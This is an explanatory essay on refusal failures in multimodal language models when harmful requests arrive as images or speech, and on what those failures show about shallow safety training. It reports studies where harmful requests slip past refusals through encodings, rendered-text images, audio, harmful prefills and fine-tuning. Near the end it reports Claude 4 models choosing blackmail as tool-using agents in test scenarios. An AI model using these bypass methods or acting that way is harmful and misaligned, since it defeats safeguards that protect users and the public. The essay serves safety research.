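# Refusals that fail on images and speech as evidence about the depth of safety training

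## How refusal is trained and how images and speech reach a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. Their developers also train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon or defrauding someone. Researchers call this *refusal*. Many models now also accept pictures and recordings, and some of them refuse a harmful request when it is typed but answer it when it comes in a picture or a recording. Many researchers trace this failure to mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. To judge that explanation, readers need to know how a model learns to refuse and how a picture gets into a program built for text.

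### Learning to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over an enormous body of text. The smaller version of Olmo 3, an open text model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Safety training comes afterward.

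The simplest kind of safety training is imitation. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with an answer that declines, and mix these pairs into a much larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model so that the example answers become more probable, by lowering the quantity

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

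Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the request and the answer so far. The formula has no term for harm. Training treats "I can't help with that" as the right answer to a request for a poison recipe because the example contains it, just as it treats "Paris" as the right answer to a question about the capital of France. The model could therefore learn to respond to the harm in the request or to some wording that the harmful examples happen to share.

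Refusal training does not require many such examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs, which was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Olmo 3's developers used a similar proportion. About 90,000 of the roughly 2.27 million prompts in the fine-tuning set for their smaller reasoning model concern safety.

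Another method trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In a safety pair, the chosen answer is typically a refusal and the rejected answer complies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety dataset, takes both answers from the model being trained. In its main category of harmful requests, the dataset has 91,642 fine-tuning examples but only 1,758 preference pairs, because after fine-tuning the model no longer complied with most of the prompts and so produced no answer to use as the rejected one.

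Developers can also use ratings directly through reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a person or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) give a simple scoring rule in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. A judge model grades the answer to a harmful request from 1 (a refusal, or no real help) to 5 (complete help), and an answer without visible reasoning that receives a grade of $g$ earns a reward of $(5-g)/4$. For harmless requests, the grade measures helpfulness and the reward is $(g-1)/4$, so a model that refuses everything scores badly on these.

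Latif and colleagues also measured what these stages do to Olmo 3. They put harmful requests from a standard test set, SORRY-Bench, to the smaller model at successive points in its training, and a judge model marked which answers were unsafe. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning the figure for the version without extended reasoning was 3.0%. It rose again with preference training and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning, so in this model imitation did nearly all of the work. (The 39.0% does not mean that the base model refused the other 61%. The judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, and a useless answer passed as safe.)

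Safety training also makes models refuse some harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that the instruction tuning that made models safer also increased over-refusal. Partly for this reason, developers have moved away from a single stock apology. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report from the chipmaker Nvidia on one of its text models, describes training the model to respond in several ways: refusing with a brief explanation, pointing to a helpline, or answering only the harmless part of a request.

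### From pixels and sound to tokens

Inside a language model a token is a list of numbers, a vector, and the model computes with these vectors and never with letters. Anything that a program can convert into vectors of the right length can therefore stand in the same sequence as the words. Most models that accept pictures or sound exploit this, and they have three parts: an encoder for the new modality, a connecting layer, and the *language backbone*, which is the text model itself. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, write the parts as functions. In their terms, a picture $v$ with a typed prompt $p$ leads to the answer

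$$f_{\text{LLM}}\big(f_{\text{proj}}(f_{\text{vis}}(v)),\; p\big),$$

where $f_{\text{vis}}$ is the encoder, $f_{\text{proj}}$ the connecting layer and $f_{\text{LLM}}$ the backbone.

Another Nvidia report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), describes the steps for a model that takes text, images, video and audio. The system first cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512-by-512 picture yields 1,024 patches. The encoder, a network already trained on a large set of images, turns the patches into vectors that describe their content. A further step reduces the number of vectors to a quarter. The connecting layer, a small network also called a projector or merger, then converts them into vectors of the length that the backbone expects. The backbone processes these vectors much as it processes words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the Qwen 2.5 VL models, the patch vectors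 go into the context "like the embedding of any other token".

This sequence need not include a picture's words as text. If the picture shows a sentence, which researchers call *rendered text*, the backbone receives vectors for patches of the picture and has to recover the sentence from them.

Sound reaches the model in a similar way. The Nemotron system converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder condenses this to about 12.5 vectors per second, and a second connecting layer fits them to the backbone. A request that takes five seconds to speak becomes about 60 vectors, while the typed version might take 15 or 20 tokens. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) examines five audio models, including one with a different design, DeSTA2.5,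 which passes the backbone a written transcript along with the sound.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of vision models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a common order for training the parts to work together. Alibaba first trained only the connecting layer, on about 67 billion tokens of data covering captioned pictures, visual knowledge and text in images, and kept the encoder and the backbone fixed. It then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of mixed material, so the backbone is no longer quite the same text model.

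Little of this material teaches refusal. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that the usual methods of adding vision include no further safety training and few harmful examples, so whatever safety the finished model has comes mostly from its text backbone. D'Incà and colleagues say the same of multimodal models in general and explain that unsafe pictures and videos are harder to collect than unsafe sentences.

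Newer training recipes do include some safety examples. The first stage in which Nvidia trained all of the Omni model's modalities together used 30.5 million samples, including about 14,000 text samples and 9,000 image samples for safety. The published breakdown lists no spoken safety samples, so there were apparently none. The next stage used safety data from the text model Nemotron 3 Super, and a later phase of reinforcement learning was also partly aimed at safety.

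### Added encoders and joint training

*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A concatenation architecture connects a ready-made image encoder to an existing language model through a lightweight layer. A native architecture learns to handle images and language within one jointly trained system, in some cases without a separate encoder.

The two designs process pictures differently. Zhu and Wu compared three models of each type, measuring at each layer how far the picture and word vectors had moved from their starting state. In the concatenation models, the word vectors changed first, while the picture vectors kept the encoder's structure through the early layers. In the native models, the picture vectors began to change much earlier, alongside the word vectors. Zhu and Wu acknowledge that the six models also differ in their training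 data and methods, so architecture may not fully explain the difference.

The term "native" covers several ways of building a multimodal model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by how deeply they combine modalities. In late fusion, developers connect encoders and a language model that have already been trained. In mid-fusion, separate encoders feed a backbone that trains jointly on all modalities. In early fusion, used in Meta's Chameleon, all modalities share one space from the start, without independent encoders. The paper counts both mid-fusion and early fusion as native. It therefore counts Qwen3-VL, which it classes as mid-fusion, as native, even though the model has a separate image encoder and was developed from a text model. For studying refusal, it is more useful to know whether the backbone learned language, and perhaps refusals, before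 it received any images.

### Measuring the gap

The *refusal rate* is the share of a set of requests that a model declines. For $n$ requests in modality $m$,

$$R_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{(m)},$$

where $r_i^{(m)}$ is 1 if the model refuses request $i$ in that modality and 0 if it does not. Someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. D'Incà and colleagues look for stock phrases such as "I am sorry". Foo and Lee look at the first token of the answer and compare how strongly the model leans toward openers like "Sorry" and toward openers like "Sure". Xu and colleagues instead have another model judge whether the answer is toxic, which is a slightly different question. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a set of tests for models that take both pictures and sound, includes a case that shows the difference: a model began to comply with a harmful request, drifted into warnings about its effects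 on society, and so gave an answer that was safe without being a refusal.

A *matched pair* is two versions of one request that have the same meaning but differ in modality or form. For example, a user can type "Write a text message that tricks my grandmother into telling me her bank password," send a picture of those words in black letters on a white page, or send a recording of a voice reading them aloud. Any two of these make a matched pair.

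Researchers build their pairs in different ways. Foo and Lee had a synthetic voice read out 588 harmful requests word for word. Xu and colleagues started from 20,531 harmful images and had a model caption each one. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs a typed request with a version that combines text and an image. A word-for-word reading keeps more of the original than a caption does, so "the same meaning" is a stricter standard in some experiments than in others.

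The *modality gap in refusal* is the refusal rate on text minus the rate on matched versions in another modality, such as $R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{image}}$ for images. If a model refuses 80 of 100 typed requests and 50 of the same requests as pictures, the gap is 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of about this size in the two more cautious of their four open models. Because the gap is a difference of averages, it can be zero even when a model treats every request inconsistently. This would happen if the model refused half of the requests only as text and the other half only as pictures.

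### Activations and directions

Refusal rates measure only a model's output. To study how the model produces that output, researchers record its *activations*, the vectors that the network computes for each token at each layer. In the models that Zhu and Wu compared, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. To find a *direction* in that space related to refusal, D'Incà and colleagues run a model on harmful requests that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers, average each group's activations at a given layer, and subtract one average from the other: $d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$. How far a new request's activation lies along $d$ indicates how much it resembles the refused group. Researchers can also push the activation along $d$, or remove its component in that direction, while the model runs. If this makes refusal more or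 less likely, $d$ is a *refusal direction*. Such an experiment shows an effect on the model's behavior, whereas measuring activations alone shows only a correlation. The same method works on activations from images and speech, since these also pass through the backbone's layers.

Suppose a model refuses the typed request about the grandmother's password but writes the message when the same words arrive as a picture or a recording. What does that show about its refusal training?

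## The argument from failed refusals to shallow training, premise by premise

Researchers who treat such a failure as evidence about refusal training usually build on *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, which covers only typed requests. The paper proposes two explanations for why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, despite extensive safety training, still answered some harmful requests when users reworded or disguised them.

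One proposed explanation for failed refusals is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. Given a harmful request, the model may comply because it was trained to follow instructions, even though it was also trained to refuse such requests.

The other is mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does.

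To test this, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests, adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and put them into a text encoding that GPT-4 and Claude could both read. In plain text, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. In the encoded test with the largest effect, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%, but that test changed more than the form of the request. In two simpler versions, GPT-4 answered 9% and 16%, or three and five requests, compared with one in plain text. The original evidence that a change of form alone defeats refusal was therefore thin. Wei and colleagues also call their confirmation of the hypothesis indirect, because both companies keep their models private.

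A weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. In the test that had the largest effect on GPT-4, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. GPT-4's ability to read the encoding made it newly vulnerable to these requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. They called for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

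Images and speech look like a case of mismatched generalization, since developers who add image or speech input to a text model often add little safety training for it. They also allow a cleaner test than most rewordings, because a picture of a sentence still contains the whole sentence.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument from a matched pair to a fault in safety training has five premises:

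1. The two versions of the request mean the same and would do the same harm.
2. The model understands both.
3. It refuses one and answers the other.
4. A model whose refusals followed harm would treat the two alike.
5. Nothing outside the safety training explains the difference.

Zhang and colleagues reason in nearly this way. They gave six models 972 matched pairs of text and text-with-image requests. All six refused fewer of the harmful requests in the text-with-image versions. Refusal rates fell by an average of 31.6 percentage points in the four open models, by 26 points in GPT-5.4-mini and by 22 points in Gemini-3-Flash. When asked whether the two versions had the same intent, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash each answered yes for at least 97% of the harmful pairs. GPT-5.4-mini also classified the open models' answers to the image versions, and judged that 83% to 98% of each model's answers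 addressed the harmful intent at least in part. Zhang and colleagues infer that the failure lay in the safety mechanism rather than in perception.

The two checks support the premises about meaning and understanding, although only 25% of the answers from one model, LLaVA-NeXT, fully addressed the intent. Neither check tests how a model would behave if its refusals depended on harm, or whether the failures have causes outside the safety training.

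Some models also show no gap between text and audio. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of tests for speech models, found that refusal of explicitly harmful requests stayed high when they moved from text to audio, and even rose for Google's Gemini models. But *RedVox* (2026), which tests speech models in several languages, found that speech was the riskiest kind of input, with unsafe or controversial answers to between 10% and 44% of requests. The premise about meaning is hard to dispute in one *RedVox* test, where the researchers left a harmful request as typed text and attached a recording of silence or noise. Open models gave more unsafe answers when the recording was attached, up to 20 points more for Voxtral. Because the words were the same, the difference came from the presence of audio.

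### Three conclusions

Researchers draw conclusions of very different strength from such pairs. The table lists three, from the most modest to the most ambitious.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is not invariant to form | 1 and 3 | Nothing |
| Refusal follows surface features and not harm | All five | Evidence that the surface feature triggers refusal when harm is absent |
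| Safety will fall behind as capability grows | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Evidence about how the gap changes from weaker to stronger models |

People who call safety training shallow usually mean the claim about surface features, but the forecast about capability does not depend on that claim. Even if a model refused on the basis of harm for all the inputs its safety training covered, its refusals might still fall behind its abilities if those abilities kept spreading to inputs the training had not covered.

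### What invariance would require

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) formally define invariance in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. A one-to-one mapping between two sets of requests, such as typed sentences and pictures of the same sentences, is *structural* if every linked pair meets two conditions. The two requests must have the same core meaning, which researchers can establish either by specifying a transformation that reasonably preserves meaning or by measuring the similarity of the two texts with a separate model. They must also be equally harmful, meaning that a yes-or-no classification would label both safe or both unsafe.

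Now write $S(x) = 1$ if the model's response to request $x$ is safe and $S(x) = 0$ if it is not. The model is *M-link safe* if, for every $x$,

$$S(x) = 1 \iff S(M(x)) = 1.$$

A safe response to either member of a pair then guarantees a safe response to the other. Broomfield and colleagues call it *strong structural safety generalization* when this guarantee holds across a whole class of equivalent requests, and in their experiments, current models fell far short of it.

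This condition requires only consistency, so a model that carried out every harmful request in both forms would satisfy it, as would a model that refused everything. A single request that the model refuses as text but answers as a picture violates it. No finite experiment can show that the condition always holds, so researchers estimate how often it fails. Suppose that out of $n$ pairs, $b$ get a safe response only in the original form and $c$ only in the changed form. The gap between the two safe-response rates is zero whenever $b = c$, but the condition requires $b = c = 0$.

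Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, counted such failures within text. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms each, the original plus four rewordings or translations, and sent them to five models. For GPT-4o-mini and one translation, 24 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one ($b$) and 2 went the other way ($c$), so unsafe answers rose by 5.9 points. This was the only significant increase in 20 comparisons, and in five others the changed form made the model significantly safer. Yet between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other. Chance variation does not account for this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, no request went from a safe answer to an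 unsafe one.

Refusal varies with the form of a request even when every version is text. Researchers testing images should therefore measure how often rewording alone changes the outcome before they attribute any changes to the image.

### From inconsistency to surface features

The step from "refusal varies with form" to "refusal follows form" relies on an idea that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and position predicted the right answer equally well. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to use position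 instead of shape.

A model given safety training on typed requests may have learned a rule about harm or a rule about wording, and more typed tests cannot show which. Testing it with the same request in a picture or a recording can, because this changes the form of the request without changing the harm.

The comparison is not exact, because refusal often falls only part of the way. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL refused 82% of the text versions and 50% of the image versions. Something in the image versions still led to those refusals, and it may have been the harm. LLaVA, whose refusal rate fell from 42% to under 1%, is much closer to the network that had learned positions. Even if refusals disappeared entirely, that would rule out the intended rule without identifying the one the model had learned.

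A gap can also arise in a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests equally well in both modalities but is less ready to refuse in one of them. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two possibilities with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, and let $z$ convert a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Then

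$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and $c$, which earlier stood for a count of pairs, now measures the model's overall reluctance to refuse.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful typed requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 2.12. When the requests come as pictures, it refuses only 50% of the harmful ones. If it still refuses 10% of the harmless ones, $d'$ has fallen to 1.28, and the model has become worse at telling the two kinds apart. If it now refuses only 1.7% of the harmless ones, $d'$ is still 2.12, and only its threshold for refusing has risen. The modality gap in refusal is 30 points in both cases, so researchers who test only harmful requests cannot tell which case they have.

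Gupta and Tanwisuth found that reluctance changes easily. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Across 13 models, the type of system prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in $c$ that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in $d'$. They did not vary modality, so it remains open whether an image or a recording has the same effect.

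A defender of the argument can reply that a model that followed harm would have no reason to become more reluctant, since the harm is the same in both versions. This is a fair reply, and it confirms that refusal is not invariant to form. It does not show that refusal ignores harm. People are inconsistent in a similar way, as Broomfield and colleagues point out: their judgments of an outcome depend on whether someone describes it in terms of gains or losses. Few would conclude that people do not care about outcomes. (Broomfield and colleagues add that the inconsistencies of models take different forms, and that a person would be unlikely to react so differently to the changes of structure they tested.)

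There may be good reasons for a model to respond differently to a typed request than to the same request in an image or recording. The user may want the words in a photograph described or translated, and when a recording is hard for the model to make out, the harmfulness of the request is also harder to judge.

Harmless requests provide the missing evidence, because if refusal follows some feature of the wording, models should also refuse harmless requests with that feature. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports this pattern in models that accept images. Fine-tuning had tied refusals to superficial patterns in the text, so small changes of wording got past the safeguards and the models refused harmless questions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each example answer in the training data into the statement that declines and the reason given for declining, and finds that the statement itself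 contributes substantially to needless refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) similarly concludes that refusal of pictures depends on how much harmful text a picture reveals, not on the harm it shows.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check on 250 harmless requests. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of these were answered in their original form but refused in at least one other. Refusal based on surface features would produce this result, but so would simple instability under rewording. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the harmless requests were not counterparts of the harmful ones.

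### How much a gap should change one's mind

The premise that nothing else explains the difference is the hardest to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the general difficulty to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that scientists always test a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the set is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. They also looked for another planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but in that case the theory was wrong.

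Likewise, if refusal tracks harm, we can predict that the model will refuse the picture only by also assuming that the model can read the picture well enough, takes the words in it as a request, and has no competing task. The last assumption can fail in practice. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) studies harmful requests spread over several images and includes a manual review of the unsafe answers. In the most common kind, the model appeared to put solving the puzzle posed by the images ahead of its safety constraints. This looks like competing objectives and need not involve mismatched generalization.

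*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model's failure on a task always shows that it lacks the ability being tested.

Bayes' rule shows how much such alternatives matter. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a researcher starts out with no preference between two hypotheses, that a model's refusals follow form and that they follow harm, and gives each a probability of 50%. She expects to see a large modality gap 80% of the time if refusal follows form, and 10% of the time if it follows harm. She then runs the experiment and finds a large gap. Her probability for "form" becomes

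$$P(\text{form} \mid \text{gap}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89.$$

Now suppose she learns that models often misread pictures of the kind she used. A model that follows harm may then fail to refuse because it has not recovered enough of the request, so she would expect a large gap 60% of the time even under the "harm" hypothesis. The same observation gives

$$P(\text{form} \mid \text{gap}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57.$$

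The gap is as large as before, but she has moved only 7 points from where she started. The size of her shift depends on the ratio of the two expectations, which has fallen from 8:1 to 4:3.

If she repeated the experiment on more models, five independent results at 4 to 3 would raise her estimate to about 81%. But if all five experiments use the same hard-to-read pictures, the results are not independent, and she should stay closer to 57%. A single check that the models read the pictures correctly would be more useful than all the repetitions, because it could bring the 60% back down toward 10%.

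The calculation assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true, although refusal could depend on both the harm and the form of a request. Its result also depends on the numbers the researcher puts in. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian way of dividing blame between a theory and its background assumptions begs the question against those who think no such division is possible, and proposes an alternative.

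### From present models to stronger ones

Supporting the forecast that safety will fall behind requires comparing models at different levels of capability, which no single set of matched pairs can do. Wei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* adds two more comparisons, each between a model and a version with enhanced reasoning. In both, the version that understood the requests better also gave more unsafe answers. Some of the weaker models' apparent safety therefore probably came from failing to understand the requests.

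These comparisons show how a gap can open, but growing capability could also close one. A stronger model may represent a sentence and a picture of that sentence more similarly, so that what it has learned about refusing the sentence carries over to the picture. Developers can also extend safety training to new domains, and Wei and colleagues think scale may make mismatched generalization worse if they do not.

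Translation offers a small precedent. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models of the time often answered harmful requests that had been translated. Zhou and colleagues found that translation into Chinese significantly increased unsafe answers in only one of five later models. They attribute the difference partly to better safety on translated requests and partly to the earlier studies' failure to check that the requests kept their harmful intent.

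## What "deep" and "shallow" can mean for safety training

Researchers use "shallow" for several properties of safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for example, calls such training "fundamentally shallow" because a few harmful examples can undo it, it mainly changes the first words of a response, and it relies on a small share of a network's neurons. These are separate findings, and none concerns images or speech. The table names five senses of depth.

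| Name | Safety training is deep in this sense if | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | It changes the model's predictions throughout a response and not only in the first few words | Compare the model's predictions with the base model's at each position |
| Durability | Refusals survive further training | Fine-tune the model on other data, then measure refusal again |
| Spread | Refusal depends on many parts of the network | Disable parts until refusals stop |
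| Coverage | Refusals extend to a wide range of harmful inputs | Try forms and situations that the training left out |
| Grounding | Harm triggers refusal, and not something that merely tends to accompany harm | Separate the two and see which one refusals follow |

### The first few tokens

The best-known evidence concerns token depth. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their base versions. They took 330 harmful requests and had a third model, whose safeguards no longer worked, write a harmful answer to each. At every position $k$ in these answers, they measured how far the chat model's prediction of the next token differed from the base model's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

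$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models make the same prediction.

In a made-up example, a response can begin only with "I" (the start of a refusal) or "Sure". If the chat model gives these tokens probabilities of 96% and 4%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.05. If, later in the response, the chat model splits 55–45 between two possible tokens and the base model splits 50–50, the divergence is only 0.005.

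Qi and colleagues found this pattern in both pairs of models: a high divergence over the first few tokens and a much lower one after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. A model can still look safe in ordinary tests, because the probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

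Training can bring this close to zero by lowering only the first factor, the probability of the opening token.

A second experiment showed how much the first words of a response matter. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to start one.

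The reverse also holds. The Llama chat model gave a harmful response 42% of the time when its response was started with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when it was started with 40. Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a response starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. The two rates dropped to 2.8% and 4.5%, and the divergence at later positions rose.

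### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues note that ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn about later positions in a response. People who write example refusals do not start them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for how it would continue one.

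*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds an explanation based on how the training updates work. A language model tends to continue whatever kind of response it has begun, which Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call *autoregressive consistency*. Formally, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position in the response after which the base model gives every next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

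Supervised fine-tuning has little effect on tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is $p - 1$. A base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, so the derivative has a magnitude of 0.98. A few words later, the rest of the refusal is predictable, and at a probability of 0.90 the magnitude is only 0.10. Lyu and colleagues prove, for fine-tuning and for one common form of preference training, that the model's late predictions stay close to the base model's when late tokens are predictable enough and the training steps are small enough.

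Their measurements support a weaker version of this. In the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but leveled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half of its maximum. Training should therefore favor early tokens, but the proof does not establish that learning nearly stops at later ones, because it assumes probabilities near 1. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a related account, in which the training signal decays at later positions.

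Lyu and colleagues also argue that safety training should aim for more than greater token depth. They trained Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues had done. When the response began with 50 tokens of harmful text, the model gave a harmful answer 9% of the time, compared with 80% for a version trained only on ordinary refusal examples. But when the harmful text appeared at a random point after a refusal had begun, the figure was 22%. Training on harmful text at random points reduced that to 3.4%. The earlier training had taught the model to recover mainly at positions like those in its training examples.

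Newer methods show that low token depth, where safety training mainly affects the opening of a response, is a property of particular training recipes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each unsafe token. Its staged training raised the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, which corresponds to making these tokens roughly 8,000 times less likely, rather than 27 times. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence is concentrated around a passage in which the model assesses the request and decides what to do.

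### Signs of harm late in a response

A model may still represent internally that an answer is harmful while it continues writing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in models from several families. The conversations given to chat models contain markers, including one that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers inserted this marker again in the middle of a response and recorded the model's activations there. A linear classifier trained on labeled conversations could tell from these activations whether the response was harmful with over 99.5% accuracy, and it still caught nearly all harmful responses 2,500 tokens in. The activations at the most recent word of the response were much less informative.

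The classifier's accuracy shows only a correlation, but reinserting the marker often made models refuse without any classifier. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. When the researchers reinserted the marker, it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. Information about the harm was still available to the model and could lead to a refusal. Low token depth is compatible with a model that detects harm throughout a response but does not normally act on it after the opening.

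### Durability and spread

Token depth and durability are connected. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and within six training steps its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens the most. When they trained with a method that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens, the rate after the full fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limits.

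Yet a model can have one property and lack the other. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 that already had the deeper kind of training. It still refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but after 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it refused about 10% of the time. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) traces low durability to a different cause, which it calls elasticity. A fine-tuned model drifts back toward its pretrained behavior, and the more alignment training it has had, the faster it drifts. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which models that saw more aligned examples start out better but deteriorate faster. On this account, additional safety training can make refusals both stronger and less durable.

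As for spread, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) traced the safety of Llama 2 chat models to about 3% of their weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) spread refusal more widely by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Refusal that depends on few components is easier to disable, but we can't tell from this what triggers it. A model could use most of its network to judge whether a request is harmful and then pass the result through a few components. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations as only a hypothesis, tied to particular models and interventions.

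### Coverage

Mismatched generalization concerns coverage, meaning the range of inputs on which safety training works. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that coverage will usually be narrow, because reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. Safety training would then only make existing patterns of refusal more likely, and would probably not extend to inputs unlike those in training. This argument is weaker than it looks, because its premise comes from studies of reasoning. Also, if pretraining has already given the model a broad concept of harm, training that ties refusal to this concept could work on inputs very different from the training examples.

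Research at Anthropic, which develops Claude, provides evidence of both deep and shallow safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose harmful actions, such as blackmail, when acting as agents with software tools in fictional scenarios. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to those conversations, harmful actions in the scenarios fell substantially, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them. A superficial feature of the training inputs had therefore limited how far the good behavior extended.

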